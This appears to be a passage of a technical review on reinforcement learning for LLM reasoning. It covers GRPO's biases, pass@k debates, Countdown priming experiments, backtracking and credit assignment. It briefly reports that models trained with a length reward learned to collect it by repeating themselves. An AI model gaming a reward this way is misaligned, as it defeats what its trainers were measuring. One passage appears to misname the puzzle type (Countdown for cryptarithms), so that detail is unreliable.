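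Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes the same division as an adaptive weighting. At a success rate of p, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so rare successes and rare failures get the most weight. Liu and colleagues call this a bias because the update no longer follows the gradient of average accuracy, which training is meant to raise. The extra weight on hard questions might encourage search, since a second attempt is most useful where the first often fails.

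Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean reward, and every token in a rollout receives it in full, regardless of the rollout's length. They compared Dr. GRPO with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using MATH questions and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

At first, responses grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while under Dr. GRPO they did not. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, with about the same accuracy. So the bias explains only part of the growth in length. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so their separate effects are unknown, and it measured length and accuracy rather than reflection.

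Dr. GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same credit. So if the extra text under GRPO contained more reflection, the cause was how GRPO weights rollouts of different lengths, not the uniform credit within each rollout. A study that attributes longer reasoning to GRPO's uniform credit could easily be confusing these two causes.

### How far the criticism reaches R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues suggest that the length bias may have contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's responses. But they take GRPO's formula from *DeepSeekMath*, which divides by response length, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* omits that division. It treats each response as a single unit, so every token of a wrong answer carries the full −0.58, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 4,000. The formula still divides by the standard deviation, so the second bias applies to R1-Zero as published.

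DeepSeek's code may not have matched the published formula. Liu and colleagues surveyed PPO implementations and found that they often divide by length, even though the PPO formula has no such term.

Their measurements of response length, though only indirect evidence, give no sign that the length bias was the main reason for R1-Zero's longer responses. On the 500 MATH questions, the average correct answer grew from 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong answer grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas a strong length bias should have lengthened the wrong answers more. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out responses that hit the length limit, and because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are probably harder than those V3-Base got wrong.

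The choice of algorithm can also affect length through the penalty for drifting from the reference model. PPO usually subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token, and DeepSeek notes that the accumulated penalty may implicitly discourage long responses. GRPO puts the penalty in the training objective instead, which removes that restraint. An algorithm can therefore allow longer reasoning for reasons unrelated to how it assigns credit for the answer.

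### Whether training creates abilities or amplifies them

If V3-Base already reflected, reinforcement learning may only have made reflection more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this claim about reasoning in general in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They use pass@k as evidence, which is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. When k is large, pass@k shows how many of the problems the model can solve at all.

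Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

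Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In their own training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

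Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct solution with sound reasoning. For the trained model, the figure was 23 of 25. Results were similar on programming problems, which are hard to pass by guessing because an answer has to pass every test.

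They also picked out correct base-model solutions to the hardest 2024 AIME questions from 2,048 samples. These solutions tended to be long and to contain reflection. A base model can thus reach a correct answer with the kind of reasoning associated with R1-Zero, though perhaps very rarely.

Their claim that *all* of a trained model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model has weaker support. It rests partly on the finding that the trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model was quite likely to generate them. But this test covered only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model per problem.

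In another sense the claim is almost true by definition. A language model gives nearly every text at least a tiny probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution after enough attempts. The claim therefore matters only if the base model succeeds within a realistic number of attempts, and they argue that 128 or 1,024 is realistic.

Even then, pass@k counts a problem as solved if one answer in hundreds is right, and without a verifier nobody would know which one. A trained model that detects its own error and tries again can give the correct answer in a single response. Making that behaviour reliable changes what the model can do for a user, even if the base model did the same thing once in a thousand attempts.

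Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, bears more directly on credit assignment. They trained the same model with each algorithm and measured the gap between the trained model's accuracy and the base model's pass@256, their estimate of the best achievable accuracy. On new problems of the same type, the gap ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 points. The choice of algorithm made almost no difference to accuracy, even though PPO, unlike GRPO, can use its critic to give different tokens different credit. None of the six used process rewards.

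By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tried. They conclude that imitating a stronger model can introduce new reasoning patterns, whereas current reinforcement learning cannot. Their main experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model.

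### A proof that success rates rise

Mroueh studied the same issue mathematically, in an idealised version of GRPO. The reward is 1 or 0, there is no limit on the size of an update, and each round of training finds the best possible model given a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference. The best model then has a simple form. It takes the reference model's probabilities for a question, multiplies those of all correct answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by a smaller one. If p_ref is the reference model's success rate on the question, the success rate after round n is

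$$p_n=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}\right)}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If the exponential were 1, the expression would equal p_ref. The exponential is always less than 1, which makes the denominator smaller and the result larger. Training therefore always raises the success rate above the reference model's, wherever it settles, unless the starting rate is zero, in which case it stays at zero. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 25%, the success rate rises to 77% after one round and settles near 81%.

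Mroueh tested the theory on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using grade-school word problems. The average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it hardly changed on questions the model had never solved. The 200-token limit left little room for search, so outcome-only training can evidently raise accuracy substantially without it.

The formula also limits how much reflection can grow in the idealised setting. Suppose reflection appears in 30% of a model's correct answers to a question and 10% of its wrong ones. At a success rate of 25%, reflection appears in 15% of all answers. As the success rate approaches 100%, that share rises towards 30% but can't exceed it, because training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Real training can exceed this limit because all questions share the same parameters, so a habit that helps on hard questions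 can spread to easier ones.

Shared parameters may also explain why Yue and colleagues saw pass@k fall. In Mroueh's setting, the success rate on every solvable question rises, so pass@k should rise for every k. But a real model learns from small groups of rollouts, and an update that helps with one question can make a rare solution to another less likely. Yue and colleagues trained with eight rollouts per question, so a problem that the model rarely solves would give no signal in most groups, and little would counteract such updates.

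### Replies and newer results

Unlike Yue and colleagues, other researchers have reported that pass@k improved substantially after training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reviews both sets of results and supports the latter, arguing from theory and experiments that reinforcement learning improves small sub-tasks the model can already solve and thereby builds long reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

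For example, suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the base model could already do each step. But the explanation can be tested, because it predicts that pass@k should improve most on problems that combine many steps, each of which the model can practise separately.

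By the same reasoning, a curriculum might offer a way around the zero in Mroueh's formula. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training with a curriculum, which generally means moving from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond the abilities of its base. A problem that gives no signal at the start could begin to give one once the model has improved on easier problems. Changing the order of the problems could therefore change which attempts succeed, even if the reward still depends only on the final answer and gives every token the same credit.

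## Countdown: which starting habits training can build on

Outcome-only training can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally, so two models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this on two base models of the same size. They counted how often each model checked its work and backtracked, then altered those habits before training to see whether this changed the results.

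### The game

Their task was Countdown, a number puzzle from a television game show. The player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number once. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. A model might write:

> 30 + 4 = 34, and 34 − 3 = 31. That leaves 25, but 31 + 25 = 56 and 31 − 25 = 6, so this doesn't work. I'll start from the target instead. 32 = 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 25, 30 and 3. 30 − 25 = 5, and 5 + 3 = 8. So (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

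The passage contains all four behaviours that Gandhi and colleagues counted. Comparing 56 and 6 with the target is verification, and giving up on 31 is backtracking. Reasoning from 32 to 8 × 4 is backward chaining, and deciding to make 8 first is setting a subgoal.

In Countdown, a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. There are then 12 second moves and 4 third moves, which makes 1,152 sequences in all. The game needs little mathematical knowledge, so success depends mainly on how well a model searches.

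### Two models, one training recipe

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps, with four rollouts per problem and up to 1,024 tokens per response. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and using the right format earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy rose, eventually to about 60%. Llama finished at about 30%.

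GPT-4o-mini counted the four behaviours in the responses. Qwen verified and backtracked more as it improved, while Llama did little of either throughout training. Before training, the base version of Qwen already showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times larger and still rarely backtracked.

Both runs assigned credit in the same way, so credit assignment can't explain the 30-point gap. They used PPO, whose critic can vary the credit within a rollout, which suggests that verification and backtracking can grow without GRPO's uniform credit. But Gandhi and colleagues don't report how much the credit varied from token to token, so it may have been nearly uniform in practice. They chose PPO because it was more stable across settings, and they mention only anecdotally that other algorithms performed similarly.

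### Giving Llama the missing habits

If Llama did worse because it lacked these behaviours, teaching it to use them before reinforcement learning should help. Gandhi and colleagues call this priming, and they did it by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 Countdown solutions written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One set showed all four behaviours, another showed only backtracking, and three more combined backtracking with one of the other behaviours. They instructed Claude to leave out any behaviour that didn't belong in the set.

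With this priming, both models improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and Llama matched Qwen. When Llama was primed with all four behaviours, training increased its backtracking and verification and reduced its backward chaining and subgoal setting. Each of the two reduced behaviours persisted when the priming had paired it only with backtracking.

The primed models also wrote longer responses, and the extra length alone might have helped. Two control sets tested this, one with an empty chain of thought and the other with placeholder tokens that matched the length of the all-behaviours set. Llama reached only 30–35% after priming on either set, about the same as without priming. The empty chain of thought harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had started with.

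Gandhi and colleagues then primed Llama with solutions that showed all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it did as well as the Llama primed with correct solutions. The wrong solutions could teach Llama to compare a result with the target and try something else, but not which equations reach the target. Reinforcement learning could apparently make the model accurate once it had these habits.

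Every set of behaviours included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether verification or subgoals would have been enough without it. The examples also came from the same game the models were later trained and tested on.

A second intervention used more varied text. Gandhi and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-32B look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and similar text, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then built two sets of 8.3 million tokens from one of the collections, OpenWebMath, using documents that showed the behaviours for the first set and documents with almost none for the second. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved as much during reinforcement learning as Qwen-2.5-3B did, but it improved little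 after pretraining on the second.

Both sets had the same format and amount of text, so this comparison is better controlled than the one between Qwen and Llama. But for the first set only, Qwen-2.5-32B was instructed to make sure the rewritten thoughts contained the behaviours. Some of what Llama learned may therefore have come from a larger Qwen model rather than from the original web pages.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. In its model, thinking changes only the agent's internal state, so it helps only if the new state leads to better actions. The starting policy must therefore already contain useful ways of acting that a thought can trigger. In Countdown, writing "32 = 8 × 4" helps only a model that then tends to look for an 8.

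### When the checks disappear from the text

Late in training, Qwen stopped writing its checks in words, such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", and instead wrote one candidate after another until it reached the target.

Qwen was still searching and still writing out its candidates, but it no longer stated whether each one was correct. It must still have been distinguishing misses from hits, presumably in the computation that chose the next token, because it carried on after a miss and stopped after a hit. The reward gave it no reason to keep stating its judgements, and leaving them out made room for more attempts within the 1,024-token limit.

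Counting phrases such as "too high" would have made this change look like a decline in checking. The same problem affects the evidence from Kou and colleagues, whose trained models became much more accurate but hardly ever wrote "wait". Some of those models may have been checking without writing it, but the word's absence doesn't show that they were.

A model's text can omit steps of a search as well as comments on it. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, trained small models on written records of a Countdown search, then trained another model on records with one intermediate step removed. The second model solved 124 of 200 test problems, against 102 for the model that wrote out every step, so it could evidently work out the missing step without writing it.

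### Backtracking or independent attempts

Qin and colleagues, at Harvard's Kempner Institute and Microsoft Research, mainly wanted to know whether backtracking is a good use of computation. A model can instead make several independent attempts and let a program pick out a correct one. They compared the two methods by training models from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, which let them control exactly which search habits each model had seen.

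The backtracking models learned from the written-out steps of depth-first searches, which follow one line of moves to its end and then return to the last point with an untried option. The direct-solution models learned only from the successful path in each search. The backtracking models could write up to 4,096 tokens per problem, while the direct-solution models made as many separate attempts as the same amount of computation allowed.

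On Countdown, the direct model did better than the backtracking model at every level of computation. The backtracking model had copied the inefficiencies of the search it learned from, including its order of moves, and visited many dead ends that the direct model avoided. Making it larger didn't help, because its accuracy was already close to that of the search it imitated.

On Sudoku, the backtracking model did better than the direct model. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to search depth. A four-number Countdown problem takes three moves, whereas their Sudoku boards had 50 to 60 cells to fill, so starting over wastes far more work. To test this, they joined two Countdown problems into one longer problem, and the direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells in advance reduced the backtracking model's lead at the larger of two model sizes,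 but the result at the smaller size was unclear.

The comparison favours independent attempts in one respect, because it assumes a program is available to recognise a correct answer. When Qin and colleagues instead used the direct model's most common Countdown answer, accuracy was close to that of a single attempt.

They then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO on the same problems as before. The backtracking model's accuracy at 4,096 tokens rose from 51% to nearly 70%, above the 57% of the search program that had produced its training examples. It also began to solve a different set of problems than the program did, which suggests it was no longer just copying the program's search.

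After training, the direct model solved about 42% of problems in one attempt, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. The problems it now solved in one attempt were ones it could previously solve within 64. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in much larger models, where average accuracy rose while pass@k fell. Qin and colleagues used the same algorithm and reward for both of their models, so whether training improved a search or narrowed a set of guesses depended on what the model had learned to do beforehand.

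### What models learn from search traces

Qin and colleagues' models learned a working but inefficient search by imitation. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that imitation failed on a kind of cryptarithm, a puzzle in which symbols stand for digits. The solver has to work out the digits and the meaning of each operator from a few example equations. No single equation determines a digit, so a program has to try assignments and go back when they conflict.

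A search program solved about 71% of these Countdown puzzles. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model on such searches, written out as chains of thought in eleven different ways, left its accuracy between 1% and 7%. Reinforcement learning didn't help either, because the model almost never solved a real puzzle and so had almost no successes to learn from.

The author then checked 7,566 lines of the model's reasoning. On lines meant to rule out a possibility, the arithmetic was right 97–100% of the time, but the conclusion followed from it only 16–57% of the time. In one response, the model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, and then wrote on the same line that nothing matched. It had learned to write "none matches" as part of the pattern of a line, regardless of the arithmetic.

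When the author revealed which symbol stood for which digit, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. The model could carry out a calculation that led straight to the answer, but it could not search for the assignment of symbols to digits. The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided this problem by having a model memorise a catalogue of 4,205 entries and check candidates from it. The paper concludes that "what distills is memorization and verification, not search".

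That conclusion is too broad for Countdown, where Qin and colleagues' model learned to search by imitation. A Countdown attempt ends in a number that the model can compare with the target, while a cryptarithm solver must track which assignments remain possible across several equations. Even in the 2026 paper, some search could be taught. In a task about hidden rules for changing eight-bit strings, hand-written traces gave an accuracy of about 5%, but fine-tuning on the model's own successful solutions raised accuracy from 53% to 68%.

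The cryptarithm result also helps explain why priming with wrong solutions worked for Gandhi and colleagues. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write "this doesn't work" without teaching it when that is true. In Countdown, some rollouts succeed from the start, so the final-answer reward can reinforce those that reject candidates correctly. In the cryptarithms, almost no rollouts succeeded, so false rejections went uncorrected.

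### Rewarding longer reasoning

Developers can also encourage search by changing the reward. In *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave 80% of the weight to a correct answer and 20% to an exploration reward. The simplest version of the exploration reward was −C/L, where L is the response length in tokens and C is a constant. If C were 500, this term would add −0.2 to the total reward for a 500-token response and −0.05 for a 2,000-token one. The longer response would receive 0.15 more from this term whether or not it was correct, while a correct answer would add 0.8.

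They trained instruction-tuned models with PPO and compared this reward with one for correct answers alone.

| Starting model and task | Correct answer only | With the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | No search | Backtracking and verification appear |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Responses lengthen and search appears | Not needed for search to appear |
| Qwen2.5-7B, programming | No search | Responses lengthen and search appears |

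In the outcome-only results, as in those of Gandhi and colleagues, a Qwen model began to search but a Llama model did not. However, the same Qwen model searched in mathematics but not in programming, so a starting habit may be specific to one kind of problem.

One example asks for the probability that a three-digit number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. Llama trained only on correct answers miscounted the possible tens digits and answered 2/9. Llama trained with the length reward listed the ten possible endings, found that five were divisible by 4 and correctly answered 1/2. It then tried other approaches and got the same result each time.

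Examples like this matter because Ye and colleagues measured search by response length, which a reward for length will increase. The examples show backtracking and verification, but not how common they were. In many cases the models learned to get the length reward by repeating themselves, so the team tried having GPT-4o score each response for effort and creativity instead.

Ye and colleagues say that their exploration reward also compensates for PPO's drift penalty, which can discourage long responses. Llama might therefore have searched more under a correct-answer reward if the penalty had been weaker, but they didn't test that.

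Qwen2.5-32B's score on the 2024 AIME also rose from 13.3% to 23.3% after training with exploration rewards, a gain of only three problems out of 30. No comparison run used a correct-answer reward alone, so the gain can't be credited to the exploration reward.

### How penalties for failure can lead to another attempt

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can encourage repeated attempts without any reward for length. The explanation centres on failed rollouts. Suppose a model samples eight rollouts for a Countdown problem. Two hit the target with their first equation, while the other six write an equation that misses and then stop. GRPO gives every token in the six failures, including the marker that ends the response, an advantage of −0.58.

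Stopping after a miss therefore becomes less likely, and some other continuation becomes more likely. In a model that sometimes tries again, that continuation may be "Wait" and a new equation. The two successes make good first guesses more likely, but they can't directly change what the model does after a bad one, because they contain no example of it.

Setlur and colleagues tested this by comparing GRPO with GRPOMask, a version that ignores failed rollouts. On Countdown, attempts per response and response length levelled off under GRPOMask, and accuracy was lower. Ordinary GRPO also produced more distinct equations during training. Their GRPO normalised the update over tokens instead of dividing each rollout's contribution by its own length, so the length bias that Liu and colleagues identified is unlikely to explain these differences.

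If training could sample a question endlessly, learning from successes alone would push the model in the same direction as learning from both successes and failures, apart from the limits on update size. Ignoring failures would change only how much each question counts. The difference between the two methods must therefore come mostly from working with small groups. Updates based only on successes keep raising the probability of whatever text happened to succeed, and the model's responses become less varied. Penalties for failures move probability towards text the model has rarely tried. In a simplified setting, Setlur and colleagues prove that penalising the most likely action, when it is wrong, makes the model's choices more varied.

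Repeated attempts persist through training only if they also raise the chance of a correct answer, because otherwise the penalties on stopping and on continuing cancel out on average. If each attempt fails independently with probability p and the model always recognises a correct answer, the chance that all k attempts fail is pᵏ. With p = 0.9, a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. A model that can't recognise a correct answer gains little from the extra attempts, because it has no reliable way to choose which answer to submit.

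Setlur and colleagues call the necessary condition an asymmetry, meaning the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Llama-3.2-3B has this asymmetry in Countdown but little ability to check multiplication of long numbers. When it was trained with GRPO, its Countdown responses grew longer and more accurate as the team raised the token limit. In multiplication, its accuracy stopped improving and its responses didn't use all the available tokens. After fine-tuning on multiplication examples that included checks, the model wrote longer responses and made better use of extra tokens. However, the examples were correct solutions from a stronger model, so they may have improved Llama's multiplication as well as its checking.

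Setlur and colleagues' Countdown result seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.2-3B barely verified or backtracked even after training. The two teams used different algorithms, token limits and measures. Setlur and colleagues split each response at blank lines and counted the pieces as attempts, while Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to find behaviours such as explicit checks. A model that tries equations in turn without commenting on them could score high on the first measure and low on the second.

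Token limits can reverse the effect of penalties. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the limit cut off responses that might have succeeded later, and these were penalised. The model learned to stop early and benefited little from more tokens after training. Their full recipe therefore starts with easy problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens, then moves to harder problems and 16,000 tokens. The recipe raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 35.5% to 43.8%. With 32 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 65.2% to 67.2%, so the model didn't lose coverage as Yue and colleagues' models had.

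Setlur and colleagues also ran a toy version of the problem, in which a program at each step either picks one of 100 actions, only one of which is correct, or stops. Under GRPO, the average number of actions per response first rose from 15 to 45 as stopping became less likely. Once the program found the correct action often enough, it learned to pick it almost immediately, and its responses became short again. The language models' responses didn't shorten in this way, which Setlur and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding such shortcuts in real problems.

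Their explanation requires a penalty for stopping after a failed attempt, but not the same penalty for every other token. PPO could produce a similar effect if its critic had learned that another attempt sometimes succeeds. Stopping there would then count as worse than expected, but the sound steps before it might not.

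## Value functions and the case for leaving them out

A value function gives the probability that a model will end with a correct answer from a given point in its text, and PPO's critic is a learned estimate of it. A mistake usually lowers this probability, so a good critic can give the mistake negative credit even in a rollout that later recovers and earns the reward. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report on its reasoning model, argues that this could be harmful, because models learn to recover from mistakes by making them. If Moonshot is right, search developed partly because every token in a rollout received the same credit, and finer credit would suppress it.

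### Moonshot's argument

Moonshot describes a model that is partway through a solution and has two possible next steps. One leads directly to the correct answer and the other contains errors. A perfect value function would rate the step with errors lower, and standard credit assignment would make it less likely, but Moonshot calls exploring it "extremely valuable". When only the final answer counts, a model that takes the wrong step and recovers gets full credit for the whole sequence, so it can learn the pattern of trial and error.

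DeepSeek also did without a critic, but mainly because critics take a lot of compute and are hard to train. Moonshot's objection, which it presents as a hypothesis, would apply even to a perfect critic. Moonshot also left the critic out to make training more efficient. Instead of a critic's estimate, its algorithm subtracts the average reward of the rollouts sampled for the same question, as GRPO does.

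The resulting model plans, reflects and corrects itself, and it scored 77.5% on the 2024 AIME, almost the same as R1-Zero. But before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned it on a small set of long solutions designed to show planning, evaluation, reflection and the exploration of alternatives. Its search therefore isn't evidence of what a final-answer reward can produce on its own.

Moonshot also added a length penalty because responses grew much longer during training. Among the correct rollouts for a question, the shortest gain up to 0.5 in reward and the longest lose up to 0.5, before a weighting factor is applied. Long wrong rollouts lose reward too, but short wrong ones gain nothing. A rollout that goes wrong and recovers is usually longer than one that goes straight to the answer, so the penalty also discourages trial and error. Moonshot left it out of the first phase of training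 because it could slow early progress.

In a conventional tree search, a critic scores partial solutions and a program extends the most promising one. Moonshot's design is based on the more general idea that a model could learn to run a similar search within its chain of thought, since both the partial solutions and the scores can be written as text. A remark such as "this can't be right" would serve as a low score. This is a reason the model might not need a separate critic when it answers questions, but it doesn't imply that using a critic during training would be harmful.

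### The same mistake under exact and uniform credit

To put numbers on Moonshot's example, suppose a model's first step on a problem is good two-thirds of the time. The model reaches a correct answer in 90% of rollouts after a good step and 60% after a bad one. Its chance of success before the first step is therefore 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Exact credit is the change in value a step causes, which is +0.1 for the good step and −0.2 for the bad one. Trajectory-level credit is the final reward minus the expected reward of 0.8, so every token gets +0.2 in a correct rollout and −0.8 in a wrong one. The bad step gets +0.2 in the 60% of cases where the model recovers and −0.8 in the other 40%. Its average credit is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.2, the same as the exact credit from a perfect value function.

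Suppose that after the bad step, the model rechecks its work half the time and otherwise carries on. Rechecking raises its chance of success to 0.9, while carrying on lowers it to 0.3.

| Choice | Value afterwards | Exact credit | Average trajectory-level credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good first step | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Bad first step | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Recheck after the bad step | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
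| Carry on after the bad step | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The numbers in the last two rows differ between the schemes, but in both, rechecking gets 0.6 more credit than carrying on. Only that gap affects the average update. Credit that both options share cancels out, because their probabilities must sum to one and so can't both rise.

This holds for any token. If s_t is the question plus the text before token t, V_t is the value at that point and V_{t+1} is the value once the token is in place, then

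$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{t+1}-V_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

where b is any baseline that doesn't depend on the token or on what follows it. The left side is the update with trajectory-level credit and the right side is the update with exact credit. The proof takes two steps. Averaging the final reward R over everything that could follow the token gives V_{t+1}, by the definition of value. Replacing b with V_t then changes nothing, because a number that is the same for every possible next token contributes zero on average:

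$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid s_t)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

In *OPPO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat the same change in value as the ideal credit for a token. They point out that these changes add up over a rollout to the final reward minus the starting value. If a rollout takes the bad step, rechecks and succeeds, the credits are −0.2 for the mistake, +0.3 for the recheck and +0.1 for the rest. These sum to 0.2, which is the final reward of 1 minus the starting value of 0.8.

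Moonshot's argument is correct for that one rollout, where uniform credit rewards the mistake and exact credit penalises it. But it leaves out the rollouts in which the model makes the same mistake and doesn't recover. With those included, a final-answer reward discourages the mistake as much as a perfect value function would, and both encourage the recheck.

The penalty for the mistake also depends on how well the model recovers. If the model learns to recheck every time, the value after the bad step rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the same as after the good step, and the exact credit for the bad step becomes zero. A perfect value function therefore penalises a false start only as much as it lowers the model's chance of reaching a correct answer.

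Trajectory-level credit has the same average effect as exact credit, so it doesn't specifically encourage practice in recovering from errors. Moonshot might argue that such practice could justify some lost accuracy during training, because it wanted the model to learn strategies that work on new problems as well as the training ones. But encouraging that practice would require a different reward, such as the exploration reward that Ye and colleagues used.

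### What uniform credit costs in noise

The two schemes assign the same credit only on average. Exact credit gives the bad step −0.2 every time the model takes it. Trajectory-level credit gives it either +0.2 or −0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.49, more than twice the magnitude of the average. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 24 rollouts that include the bad step, or about 72 rollouts in all, since only a third include it.

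If five rollouts in a group take the bad step, there is an 8% chance that all five recover. If they do, the update from that group makes the bad step more likely. Moonshot's intuition is right about such groups, but other groups offset them with larger penalties.

Tokens that make no difference to the answer add to the noise. Li and colleagues argue that a few tokens usually decide the result, such as those that choose a strategy or carry out a key algebraic step. The others get credit that averages to zero but is rarely zero in any one rollout. If their contributions to the noise were independent, text a hundred times longer would have ten times as much noise. They aren't fully independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests why uniform credit should become less efficient as reasoning gets longer.

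Noise can also have lasting effects, because training can average it out only if the behaviour keeps appearing. A habit of rechecking that is rare at first could disappear after a few unlucky groups, and training can't reinforce it once the model has stopped doing it.

### Where the two kinds of credit come apart

The identity also assumes that the model learns only from text it has just written, using the plain policy gradient. Training methods used in practice differ from this in several ways.

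R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 minibatches, and updated the model once on each. By the last update, the model had changed 15 times since generating the rollouts. PPO and GRPO correct for this by multiplying the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The usual token-by-token ratio corrects for the change in a token's own probability but not for changes in the probability of the text before it.

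Both algorithms also clip this ratio, which removes any further push once an update has moved a token's probability far enough, often by 20%, in the direction its advantage favours. Under trajectory-level credit, the bad step receives frequent small rewards and less frequent large penalties. The large penalties move the probability further, so they are more likely to reach the limit. If clipping halved the effect of the penalties and left the rewards alone, the step's average credit would shrink from −0.2 to −0.04. Exact credit wouldn't have this imbalance, because it gives the step −0.2 every time.

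This effect may have been small in DeepSeek's work. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a clipping setting of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, while Open-Reasoner-Zero used 0.2. With a setting of 10, a probability could grow elevenfold before reaching the upper limit, and no decrease could reach the lower one. DeepSeek warns that a low setting cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

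GRPO's two divisions also break the equality. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, and dividing by response length favours long wrong answers over short ones, as Liu and colleagues showed. A study that replaces GRPO with a method that uses a critic may also remove one or both divisions, and researchers could mistake the effect of that change for an effect of finer credit assignment.

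If PPO uses the critic's estimate only as a baseline, errors in that estimate don't bias the gradient, because subtracting any baseline that depends only on the preceding text leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Errors can bias the gradient when PPO also uses the critic to estimate the reward that follows a token. The parameter λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic for this.

### Step-level credit inside a GRPO group

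GRPO has no critic, but it can still produce something like step-level credit when several rollouts begin the same way. Suppose it samples 15 rollouts for the problem above, all with the same opening sentence. Ten take the good step, and nine of these succeed. Five take the bad step, and three succeed. The mean reward is 12/15 = 0.8, so before division by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.2 and each wrong one has −0.8.

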